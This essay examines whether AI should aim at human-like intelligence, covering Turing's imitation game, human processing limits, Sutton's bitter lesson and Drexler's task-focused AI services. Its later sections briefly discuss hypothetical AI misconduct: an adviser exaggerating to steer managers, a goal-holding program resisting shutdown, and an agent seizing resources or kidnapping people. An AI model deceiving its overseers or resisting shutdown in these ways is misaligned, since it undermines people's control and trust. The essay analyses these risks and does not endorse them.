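# Human-like general intelligence as a target for AI, and the case against human cognition as its model

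## What it means to aim for human-like intelligence

One of the oldest goals of artificial intelligence (AI) research is human-like general intelligence, meaning a machine with the breadth of a human mind and, in some versions, its inner workings. The goal is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI about as broadly capable as a person. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) traces the aim from Alan Turing's work in 1950 through many of the field's largest projects, and argues that it is the wrong one. Other critics hold that human thinking is a narrow way of solving problems, or that software could take over research, programming, design and analysis without resembling a mind. Part of the disagreement arises because "human-like" covers several different aims.

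A small theorem helps to separate them. At any party of six people, at least three all know one another or at least three are all strangers to one another. A mathematician proves this in a few lines. Any one guest either knows or does not know each of the other five, so at least three of those five relations are of the same kind. Say the guest knows Ann, Ben and Carla. If any two of them know each other, those two and the guest all know one another. If no two of them do, the three are all strangers to one another. The same reasoning works if the guest is a stranger to three people.

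A brute-force search program can prove the same result without that insight. Six people make 15 pairs, and each pair is either acquainted or not, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible parties. The program lists them all, checks the 20 possible trios in each, and finds no exception. The number of parties to check grows steeply with the number of people. Ten people make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible parties, whereas the mathematician's argument already covers ten people because it applies to any six of them.

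A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, works in a third way. It writes a proof one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. The result may read exactly like the mathematician's. This proof appears often in textbooks and on websites, so the model may be reproducing a familiar pattern. On an unfamiliar theorem, it may write out repeated failed attempts before one works. A reader cannot tell from the finished proof which of these happened. All three routes establish the same theorem, provided someone checks the model's steps, but they have very little else in common.

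### Level and likeness

A human-level system performs as well as people do, by whatever means, while a human-like system works the way people's minds do, however well it performs. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call the two "logically independent" and attribute some of the confusion about AGI to the habit of substituting one for the other.

Chess is the standard example of a machine matching or exceeding human performance without thinking as people do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes Allen Newell and his co-authors, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They cautioned that someone might find a device that was to human thought "as the wheel to the human leg", very different from people in its methods but supremely effective,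 though they saw no such device in sight. Machines went on to beat the best human players, largely by searching far more positions than any person could, but general intelligence did not follow. The General Problem Solver is the opposite case. Newell and Herbert Simon presented it in 1961 as a program that simulates human thought, but its abilities fell far short of a person's.

Human-level performance and human-like methods are logically independent, but they could still be connected in practice. Some tasks may be solvable only by human-like methods, or any system good enough at human tasks may come to do them in more human ways. These are empirical claims, and stating them requires the distinction between level and likeness.

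### Yardstick, template and role

AI research can treat humans as a yardstick, a template or the holders of a role to be filled. As a yardstick, human performance measures progress regardless of how the machine works. A program that translates contracts as accurately as a professional translator meets this standard. As a template, the human mind or brain provides a design to copy. In the third case, the machine is meant to take a person's place as an employee, colleague or companion, with goals and a self that continues from one day to the next.

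Using human performance as a yardstick is the least committal of these, but it still needs care. In a chapter published by the OECD, Ernest Davis warns that examiners designed human tests to tell people apart or to judge a person's fitness for something. Such tests can leave out abilities that nearly every candidate has. A written driving exam does not check whether the candidate can recognise a bicycle, so a pass means less for a machine than for a person.

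Supporters of using human cognition as a template for AI seldom want to copy all of it. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue that AI must resemble human intelligence in certain fundamental respects but not all; it has no use for brain biochemistry, for example. They see the main problem as deciding where the similarity should lie. To justify copying something people do, they think a designer also needs a reason why any intelligent system ought to do it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu defend the template on the more practical ground that defining intelligence by performance alone gives engineers no guidance about what to build. They propose a list of architectural features drawn from cognitive science, but no working system implements it yet.

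The role raises a moral question that the other two need not raise. Dietrich and colleagues argue that a machine with a human-like psychology would register stress, including stress about events it only imagines, and that this amounts to suffering, so its welfare would count. They conclude that building such a machine because some work is too dangerous, costly or unpleasant for people would be building a slave. The argument depends on the machine's psychology, so it doesn't apply to a program that assesses insurance claims as well as a human assessor but has no inner life. Joanna Bryson, whom they cite as an opponent, rejects the argument on the assumption that AI systems will not be conscious.

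One can accept any one of the three without the others. The insurer with the claims program wants the yardstick but has no interest in copying an assessor's brain or giving the software a long-term role. Developmental roboticists use the template alone when they build robots that learn through stages known from children. Dietrich and colleagues point out that one such robot, the iCub, is an experimental platform that nobody intends as an artificial child. The role can also be adopted alone, since a software night-watchman with a standing goal and a log of its own past could fill a guard's post even if it reasoned nothing like a human and did the job worse than a guard would. Dietrich and colleagues want something close to this, namely machine colleagues that cover human weaknesses, understand the people they work with, and know when to ask for help. They borrow a little of human social psychology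 for this purpose and drop the aim of duplicating human intelligence.

### From the imitation game to the employment test

The founding statements of the goal mix these uses. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

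Turing's imitation game is an odd measure of intelligence because it rewards resemblance to humans, which can require a worse performance. In one of his sample exchanges, the player pauses for about thirty seconds over the sum of 34957 and 70764 and then answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper he says that a machine built for the game would be designed to make arithmetic mistakes, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. He also raises the deeper objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He calls this objection very strong and replies only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the game well. By that reasoning, passing the game is substantial evidence that a machine thinks, but failing it is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

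How much passing an imitation game shows about a machine's likeness to humans depends on how much of its behavior the judge can observe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 1948 version in which the judge only plays chess against a program and a person. Turing had tried something like it, and thought the judge might find it quite difficult to tell them apart. Chess moves reveal little about the process that produced them, so passing this version is weaker evidence of likeness than passing one based on open conversation.

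Turing thought that writing the program for an adult mind by hand would take too long, so he proposed building the machine by programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's mind to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Part of the education would be reward and punishment signals, which make the preceding behaviour more or less likely to recur.

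McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name, started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to have machines solve problems then reserved for humans, which uses human ability as a yardstick. They also hoped to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts, which leans towards using human cognition as a template. Where a machine can check any proposed answer, they considered having it try all possible answers in order, but set this method aside because it was inefficient, not because it was unlike human reasoning.

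Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed replacing Turing's conversational test with an "employment test" in a 2005 passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. AI programs pass when they can perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. He later required only that AI be capable of automating the jobs, not that it actually automate them, partly because, MIRI reports, he expected many present jobs to disappear as buggy-whip making had. Sample jobs on one of Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner. Cleaning requires a body, so his target is broader than intellectual work, meaning work whose product is information. It is also broader than any one person's ability, since, as MIRI acknowledges, probably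 no single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs.

Later definitions and tests of AGI also emphasise work. OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticises this definition for reducing scientific and social questions to economic ones, and adds that the term's popularity hides how little people agree on its meaning. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* combines Turing's judge with Nilsson's jobs. The judge designs a work assignment lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback, and the computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

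### How current systems are made

Developers build a language model in stages, and the stages bear differently on likeness. In the first, the network reads an enormous quantity of text, most of it by people, and learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the total

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

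where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. If it gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. Nothing in the formula mentions minds. The material, though, is a record of what people have written, mistakes and habits included, and to predict it well is in some measure to reproduce it.

Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after further training on examples of helpful answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a final number or runs software against its tests, or a second network trained on people's preferences. When a program checks only the outcome, a method that no person would use earns the same score as a familiar one. Turing had already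 noticed that teaching only by reward and punishment is weak because the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Text prediction gives a correction at every token, which partly explains why developers begin with it.

The resulting model turns text into more text. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them to what happens. To make one, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program. Suppose the goal is to fix a software bug. The program sends the model the goal and a list of permitted actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running the tests. The model writes out an action. The program carries it out, adds the result, such as an error message, to the record, and sends the longer record back to the model, which uses it to write the next action. The loop ends when the tests pass or the budget runs out.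 In the basic arrangement, the model keeps no memory of the task between calls, so any continuity the agent has comes from the record the program keeps.

Two more terms help describe what such a system needs to contain. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A self-driving car has one if it can estimate how the gap to the lorry ahead will shrink if it brakes a second later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the complaint that researchers inflate their claims by using the phrase loosely, so it helps to ask what a supposed world model predicts. A self-model is information that a system holds and uses about its own abilities, situation or internal states. The same car has a simple one if it tracks its remaining battery charge and picks a route with a charging station. Turing foresaw something more ambitious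 in 1950, a machine that would help to write its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure. Neither definition requires consciousness, and a self-model as simple as a battery gauge falls far short of the continuing self that the role calls for.

### Five positions and five questions

The table shows how people who hold each of the main positions tend to answer the questions that divide them. "No fixed view" means that the position is compatible with either answer.

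| Position | Is human intelligence general? | Does copying humans help? | Do capable systems come to resemble minds anyway? | Does replacing intellectual work take agents? | Does it take self-models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognition is a poor model for problem solving | No | Seldom | Not necessarily | No fixed view | No fixed view |
| Software can replace intellectual work without a mind | No fixed view | Not needed | Not necessarily | No | Small ones at most |
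| The brain is a useful template | Largely | Yes | No fixed view | No fixed view | No fixed view |
| Human ability is a yardstick only | Enough to measure against | Optional | No fixed view | No fixed view | No fixed view |
| Powerful systems will be agents that model themselves | No fixed view | Not needed | In having goals and self-models | Yes | Yes |

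## The case that human cognition is a poor model for problem solving

People who reject human cognition as a model for problem solving mostly argue from the conditions that produced it. The argument is scattered across several literatures, and put together it has three premises:

1. Human cognition evolved under particular limits. It had to keep an animal alive, fit inside a skull, run on the energy in that animal's food, and work with neurons, which signal slowly compared with electronics.
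2. Machines face none of these limits in the same form.
3. A design fitted to one set of limits is unlikely to be the best design under another.

If all three hold, the human mind is unlikely to be the best template for a machine that solves problems. Human performance can still serve as a yardstick, and the conclusion does not imply that people think badly. A bicycle is an excellent design for a rider who can supply about a hundred watts, but it is a poor starting point for designing a lorry. Machines have limits too, including the price of chips and electricity, but their owners can buy more of both, while people cannot expand their brains in this way.

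### Ten bits per second

The most striking human limit is speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from the better part of a century and estimated that a person doing a task handles about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their method is to pick a task, work out which actions the person might take in the next second and how probable each one is, and count only the differences that matter to the task. Formally, the information is

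I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where H(A) is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of the person's possible actions, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. That remainder is noise, and in an error-free performance it is zero.

An expert typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten bits, or the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, are enough to pick out one of 1,000 possibilities.

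People process information at roughly ten bits per second even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record-setting competitor inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second before making any moves. A memory champion who learned the order of a 52-card deck in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Estimates for some other activities are higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of ten is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

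The senses take in far more. One cone cell, a light receptor in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and calculate that the senses gather 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses.

That ratio, however, compares two different quantities. The sensory figure counts everything the cells could carry, whereas the behavioural figure counts only what affects one chosen task. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) notes that when someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, the choice of face counts towards the rate, but the finger placement, grip and corrections by touch do not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but notes that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates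 (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). The behavioural figure is best read as a limit on deliberate choice. That limit still matters most for intellectual work, because much of that work consists of deliberate choices made one after another.

People also seem unable to make up for slow thinking by following several lines of thought at once. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, but almost nothing is known about why they can't. A search program, by contrast, can examine more positions at once when it runs on more processors.

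The causes of this slowness only partly fit the first premise. Zheng and Meister reject the idea that neurons are simply poor devices, because a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. A shortage of neurons also seems an unlikely cause, since a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of how monkeys make simple decisions, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region associated with planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Energy probably plays some part, since according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, the energy needed for signalling favours firing rates below those that neurons can reach.

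Zheng and Meister give more weight to evolutionary history. Early nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in only one place and can follow only one path, so it had no need to work on several routes at once, and human thought may have inherited this limit. They concede that this doesn't explain how the brain enforces the limit. The premise's claim about survival therefore has more support than its claims about skulls and slow neurons.

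A low rate of choice is weak evidence of how good the choices are. Zheng and Meister conclude too quickly that machines will excel at any task people now perform "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". A home internet connection carries many millions of bits per second without solving any problems. Their measurements show that a machine need not work at a human pace, which is a reason to doubt human cognition as a model for AI, but the measurements don't provide a better model.

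### Small memory and biased judgement

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is also small. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can remember about seven items over short periods, though he meant the number partly as a rhetorical device. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) drew on a wide range of data and put the limit at three to five chunks. A chunk is a group of items that means something to the person, so someone who recognises 911, 007, 101 and 123 can hold twelve digits as four chunks.

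People can hold only a few items in working memory at once. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a study in which Chen and Cowan stopped participants from silently repeating lists to themselves, because rehearsal makes working memory look larger. Participants recalled about three chunks regardless of the length of the list, whether it contained single words or word pairs they had already learned. The number does vary with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall around eight digits but hold only four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. A person comparing twenty suppliers on ten criteria therefore has to write things down, while a program can keep all 200 entries available at once.

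Human judgement also errs in predictable directions. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made these biases famous in a 1974 paper on judgement under uncertainty. They traced the biases to heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes mislead. One such error is neglecting the base rate, which is how common something is before any specific evidence comes in.

Suppose that one insurance claim in a hundred is fraudulent, and that a screening check flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of honest ones. A flagged claim then has about an 8 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Among 1,000 claims, the check flags 9 of the 10 fraudulent ones and 99 of the 990 honest ones, so only 9 of the 108 flagged claims are fraudulent. It is tempting to put the chance at about 90 per cent, which overlooks how few claims are fraudulent in the first place.

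A machine that imitated this mistake would be more human-like but worse at the task. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that reproducing human error patterns may be counterproductive where a task has a correct answer, as in proving theorems or writing programs. They defend human-likeness for tasks such as judging humour or social appropriateness, where no fixed answer exists and a system needs to capture the spread of human opinion.

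Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote a book about the mind's flaws, thinks AI should supplement people where they are weak, as calculators and databases already do, and take on jobs that people would rather avoid. The weaknesses he names include shaky memory, limited computing power and anchoring, in which an initial number skews later estimates. His model is the *Star Trek* computer, which has encyclopaedic knowledge and answers questions in ordinary language but is not a replica of a human mind. He objects to copying the mind in every detail, but he still expects designers to build better machines if they study human minds first, because when he wrote, people did some things better than AI, such as understanding scenes and thinking flexibly.

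### The analogy with flight

Critics of human cognition as a model for AI often compare it with early attempts to build flying machines that imitated birds. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) argue that passing Turing's imitation game is not a sensible goal for AI and that loyalty to his vision had come to harm the field. Ford (2019) recounts that would-be aviators long tried to reproduce the details of how birds fly, while the Wright brothers focused on lift, stability and the dynamics of turning in air rather than flapping and feathers. In Ford's view, the imitation game misdirected AI in the same way that feathers misdirected the early aviators.

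The comparison holds to the extent that it shows a designer can achieve a natural ability without copying the animal that has it. It also shows what makes this safe to do. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The equation applies to a gull and an airliner alike. An engineer who knows it can see that feathers are optional and that wing area matters. Aeroplanes do still have wings, so the theory did not tell engineers to ignore birds altogether. It told them which resemblances to keep.

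Intelligence has no agreed equivalent of aerodynamics. *Artificial Intelligence: Building Birds out of Beer Cans* (2009) uses the flight analogy to propose one, a set of general laws covering both people and machines. Researchers have parts of such a theory, such as probability theory, which gives the right answer to the fraud problem whether a person or a computer is solving it. But no accepted law lets an engineer calculate from a system's design how capable it will be across many kinds of problem. Without one, nobody can say with confidence whether a small working memory matters to intelligence in general, as wings do to flight, or is incidental, as feathers are. Wang and colleagues ask for this kind of theory when they require a reason why any intelligent system should share a human feature. The flight analogy gives critics a precedent, but they have not yet done work equivalent to the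 Wrights'.

### The bitter lesson

Without a theory, researchers can still look at which methods have worked. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers have worked as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

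Chess, one of his examples, illustrates the third premise. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) recounts how brute-force search on specialised hardware beat approaches that relied on human knowledge of the game. The gap would widen over time because a search program can use a faster computer to look further ahead, while a hand-written rule about pawn structure is about as useful on a slow computer as on a fast one. Hand-coded chess knowledge suited scarce computation, and it lost when computation became plentiful.

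In the essay, Sutton objects to building in what people have found out, such as chess strategy. He wants systems that can discover things for themselves, as people can. People sometimes take this to mean that AI has nothing to learn from human minds, but a researcher could agree with Sutton and still study how children learn. He also doesn't claim that making any system larger will improve it, since the method has to be able to use additional computation.

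Language models fit Sutton's lesson only in part. Their training method is general and uses enormous amounts of computation, as he would recommend, but it draws on human writing. Their success therefore shows that learning human knowledge from data has worked better than coding it by hand, not that machines can do without that knowledge.

The lesson is also a generalisation from history, and it could fail where the conditions it depends on are absent. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) reposted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and asked how wide a range of problems suits search and learning, and what researchers should do about the rest. One likely limit is a shortage of data, because a method that improves with every extra million examples has little advantage when there are only twenty.

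### Abilities that come from limits

The best reply to the critics begins with human limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that these limits produced many of the abilities that others admire in people. The three limits he names are little time to learn, a single brain with a fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

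Limited time forces people to learn from little data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing that many. Learning from a few examples requires good inductive biases, which are whatever influences a learner's conclusions apart from the data. Griffiths contrasts human learning with that of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that trained on over 400 billion tokens. A person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would take more than 5,000 years to say that much.

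Limited computation forces people to break problems into parts. Researchers have used heavy computation to show that a Rubik's cube never needs more than 20 moves to solve, but the shortest solutions have little structure and are stored in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their methods use intermediate goals, such as completing one side, which makes them far easier to learn and short enough to fit in a booklet. Limited communication gave people a reason to develop language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals, which pass on what one person has learned to others.

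Griffiths and his colleague Falk Lieder call this approach resource-rational analysis. It asks how an agent with limited resources should use them, and then treats human thinking as an approximation to the answer. In Griffiths's formulation, the agent chooses the computation c that maximises

maxₐ E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c).

Here a is an action, u(x) is how good the outcome x would be, and E_c is the average the agent expects given the result of computation c. The formula gives a higher score to thinking that leads to better actions and subtracts a penalty for the thinking itself.

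Suppose a manager is choosing a supplier. Picking the one she used last time gives a result worth 80 on average and takes 1 unit of effort. Fully comparing every supplier gives a result worth 90 but takes 20 units. After subtracting effort, the habit is worth 79 and the full comparison 70, so the habit is the rational choice even though it produces worse decisions. On this account, many human errors result from using a small brain efficiently. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, extend the point to social life, arguing that human biases foster trust and save computation when people predict one another. But they end by suggesting that human-like social intelligence should perhaps not be AI's ultimate engineering goal.

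### When a machine has reason to copy people

The supplier example also shows that resource-rational analysis is compatible with much of the original argument. If the penalty for computation falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the habit is worth 79.99 and the full comparison 89.8, so the full comparison becomes the better choice under the same formula. A method that is rational for a person can therefore be wasteful for a machine with different constraints. Griffiths draws this conclusion himself and expects AI systems to share human traits when they face human constraints.

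Few machines face all of these constraints together. His best example is a space probe that has to make its own decisions with little power and a slow connection to Earth. Other machines face one or two. Data is sometimes very scarce in physics and cosmology, software for new customers has to adapt before they lose patience, and a self-driving car has to decide in time to brake. Human methods are a reasonable place to look for ideas in these cases. There is much less reason for a program that searches for new materials overnight in a data centre to work in human-sized steps.

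Even where a human ability is worth having, engineers may be able to get it without copying how people do it. Metalearning, or learning to learn, is one way to produce a system that learns from few examples. In the version Griffiths describes, training adjusts a network's starting values θ to minimise

Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)),

where Lₜ is the network's error on task t and the expression in brackets gives its values after one small learning step on that task. The process therefore searches for a starting point from which a single step already does well on many tasks. Griffiths compares this outer search to evolution and the learning step to an individual's experience. The resemblance is at the level of the problem, and nothing in the procedure requires the network to end up with the same inductive biases as a child.

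Resource-rational analysis may also overstate how efficient human cognition is. It explains a human limit well when lifting that limit would have required many more resources. But Zheng and Meister are puzzled that the brain seems to have spare neurons and still follows one train of thought at a time. They speculate that rapid switching between small tasks might use up the apparent surplus, in which case serial thought could be efficient after all. If it isn't, it is more likely to be inherited from animals that only had to steer their movements, and an AI designer has no reason to reproduce it.

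The critics' argument is strongest for problems with plentiful data, ample computation and checkable answers. It is weaker for machines that have to learn from little data, and weaker still for machines that work closely with people. Ying and colleagues point out that people can predict a partner more easily when it reasons as they do, which makes collaboration easier. A warehouse robot that takes a shorter but unfamiliar route may get in its human colleagues' way.

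## The case for replacing intellectual work without building a mind

Critics of human cognition as a model for AI say more about what not to copy than about what to build instead. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has the most developed alternative. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large collection of task-focused systems could do every kind of intellectual work, even far better than the best human experts, although none of them would be an artificial mind. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. A service is a task, such as translating a contract or checking the design of a bridge, done for a person or another program.

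No fixed set of services could cover every task, because people keep thinking of new tasks. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. If a hospital needs software that doesn't exist yet to read a new type of scan, a development service gathers examples, trains a system, tests it and delivers it. The software doesn't need any information about contract law to read scans. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to keep producing new capabilities, and no single product needs to have all of them.

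### Learning and competence

Drexler begins with an ambiguity in the word "intelligent", which people use both for a child who learns quickly and for an expert because of what she can already do. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems, and nobody would call her unintelligent.

Software developers routinely separate learning from working. They train a model, freeze it, and distribute copies that work without learning further. They can also pool what many copies experience. If N self-driving cars send their records to one training centre, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time a single car would need, and every car can download the model trained on it. A thousand cars driving for an hour collect more experience than a commuter who drives an hour a day does in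 two and a half years.

This removes one reason for expecting a capable machine to be a long-lived individual that changes over time. It doesn't show that frozen systems can do all intellectual work, since a researcher months into a project relies on what she has learned since it began. A services approach has to keep such knowledge in shared records or put it into the next version of the model.

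### The rational agent as an idealised person

Researchers who study advanced AI often try to avoid human psychology by modelling a machine as a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, as in Griffiths's formula but without the penalty for thinking. Drexler thinks this model is more human than it looks. It began as an idealised picture of human decision makers, and although it leaves out human values and limitations, it keeps the role that a mind plays in guiding a person's decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described human minds as a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Drexler replies that minds of every kind form a tiny cluster in the larger space of intelligent systems.

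A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anything whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This seems to count against him, but a system can meet those conditions trivially by never acting, or by acting only once, because a single choice cannot contradict another. A translation program might draw on a deep knowledge of history and chemistry, yet its task ends when it has translated the sentence it was given.

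The same point limits Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Drexler accepts this for open-ended goals. A machine told to play the best possible game of chess could use any amount of extra hardware, but one told to suggest a good move within a minute, at the lowest cost, would only waste effort by trying to acquire more.

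Drexler also compares evolved intelligence with the engineered kind:

| Feature | Evolved intelligence | Engineered intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | A separate organism | A system of components |
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| How a new copy begins | Birth and growth | A file download |
| Basis for learning | Individual experience | Pooled data |
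| How knowledge spreads | Teaching and imitation | Copying the model or its parameters |
| Skills it must have | Those needed for life in general | Those needed for a particular task |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for its purpose |
| Modifying itself | Necessary | Optional |
| Existing continuously | Necessary | Optional |
| Pursuing goals in the wider world | Necessary | Optional |

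The last three rows matter most for his case because they show that animals are poor evidence of what every intelligent system must be like. But something "optional" can still be likely, and the writer Gwern Branwen and the AI researcher Richard Ngo expect agents to win out even if nobody strictly needs them.

### Designing a spacecraft

Drexler's 2019 report is more concrete than his recent essays, which a commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* criticizes as mostly big metaphors that don't explain any mechanisms. The report's account of engineering design shows how the parts could fit together. Suppose a space agency wants an uncrewed craft to map ice near the Moon's south pole within five years, for less than $300 million.

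First, a conversational system discusses the mission with the agency's staff and turns their wishes into technical requirements, such as how detailed the map must be and how long the craft must last. This takes broad knowledge, including knowledge of what people want but forget to mention. A separate model that predicts human approval might predict that the agency would object to the craft crashing into the Apollo 11 landing site at the end of its life. The conversational system's job ends when the staff approve the requirements.

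Several design systems then work separately, each generating candidate designs, simulating them and discarding those that score badly. They need specialised knowledge of propulsion, heat and electronics, and they can reuse earlier designs from a shared library. A system can do this job without having a stake in whether its design flies.

Other systems look for faults. Say that one proposal describes a craft with a mass of 1,000 kg, of which 200 kg is propellant, and that it has to slow down by 900 metres per second to enter its planned orbit. The change in speed that a rocket can achieve is

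Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁),

where v is the speed of the exhaust and m₀ and m₁ are the craft's mass before and after the burn. With an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres per second, this design manages only about 670. It needs roughly 260 kg of propellant, so the critic rejects it. A critic that earns its score by finding real faults gains nothing by letting a rival's mistake through.

The agency's managers choose among the designs that survive, with an advisory system to explain the costs and risks. An adviser could try to steer them, and Drexler's remedy lies in how developers score its advice. If rejected advice achieves nothing, the expected result of giving it is

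P(accepted) × E[value | accepted].

An adviser might propose to the agency either design A, which would be worth 100 to it, or design B, which would be worth 80. Each has an even chance of acceptance if described honestly, but some exaggeration would raise B's chance to 90 per cent. An adviser trained to maximise the chance of acceptance multiplied by the design's value would push B, since 0.9 × 80 is 72 and 0.5 × 100 is 50. An adviser trained only on the design's value would recommend A and gain nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems that tell clients what they like to hear.

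After choosing a plan, the agency divides it into jobs. One system writes the control software while another orders parts within a spending limit, and people and machines build the craft. Some of the systems involved are agents, including the program that writes and tests the code and the craft's onboard controller, which also needs a simple self-model to track its fuel, battery and orientation. Drexler doesn't object to agents of this sort, whose goals end with their tasks, and regards them as useful products.

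Finally, monitoring systems compare test results with the forecasts, and the managers revise the plan. The project lasts five years, but the agency holds the lasting goal and keeps the knowledge needed to pursue it in the project's records. The software would have a lasting goal if the agency told one program to get the craft to the Moon and let it set its own tasks and budgets throughout. That program would have some reason to avoid being switched off before the launch. The agency might accept that risk to spend less on managers, but the engineering doesn't require such a program.

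Drexler says drug development also suits this arrangement, since it requires coordinating many skills and technologies over time. In the 2019 report, he responds to Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, who worried that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers giving all of cancer research to one system as a single task. The work already passes through laboratories, funders, regulators, doctors and patients, each of whom can refuse a proposal. This is a good reply to the claim that curing cancer requires an unconstrained agent, though a reckless developer could still build one.

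### Improving AI without a "self"

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", as each generation designed a better one. Later writers often pictured this as a single system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks this confuses an improving technology with an improving individual. If advances in AI can gradually automate any human task, they can gradually automate the remaining human tasks in AI research too, and this argument doesn't assume a system that rewrites itself.

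One system might search for better network designs and another for better training methods, while others write benchmarks or test the results. Developers use the best designs and methods to build the next set of tools, which do the same jobs faster. Chip design already works similarly: engineers use computers to design better chips, and no chip redesigns itself. When Drexler wrote, researchers had recently used reinforcement learning to discover new network structures and training algorithms. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He thought people would gradually move from doing the technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

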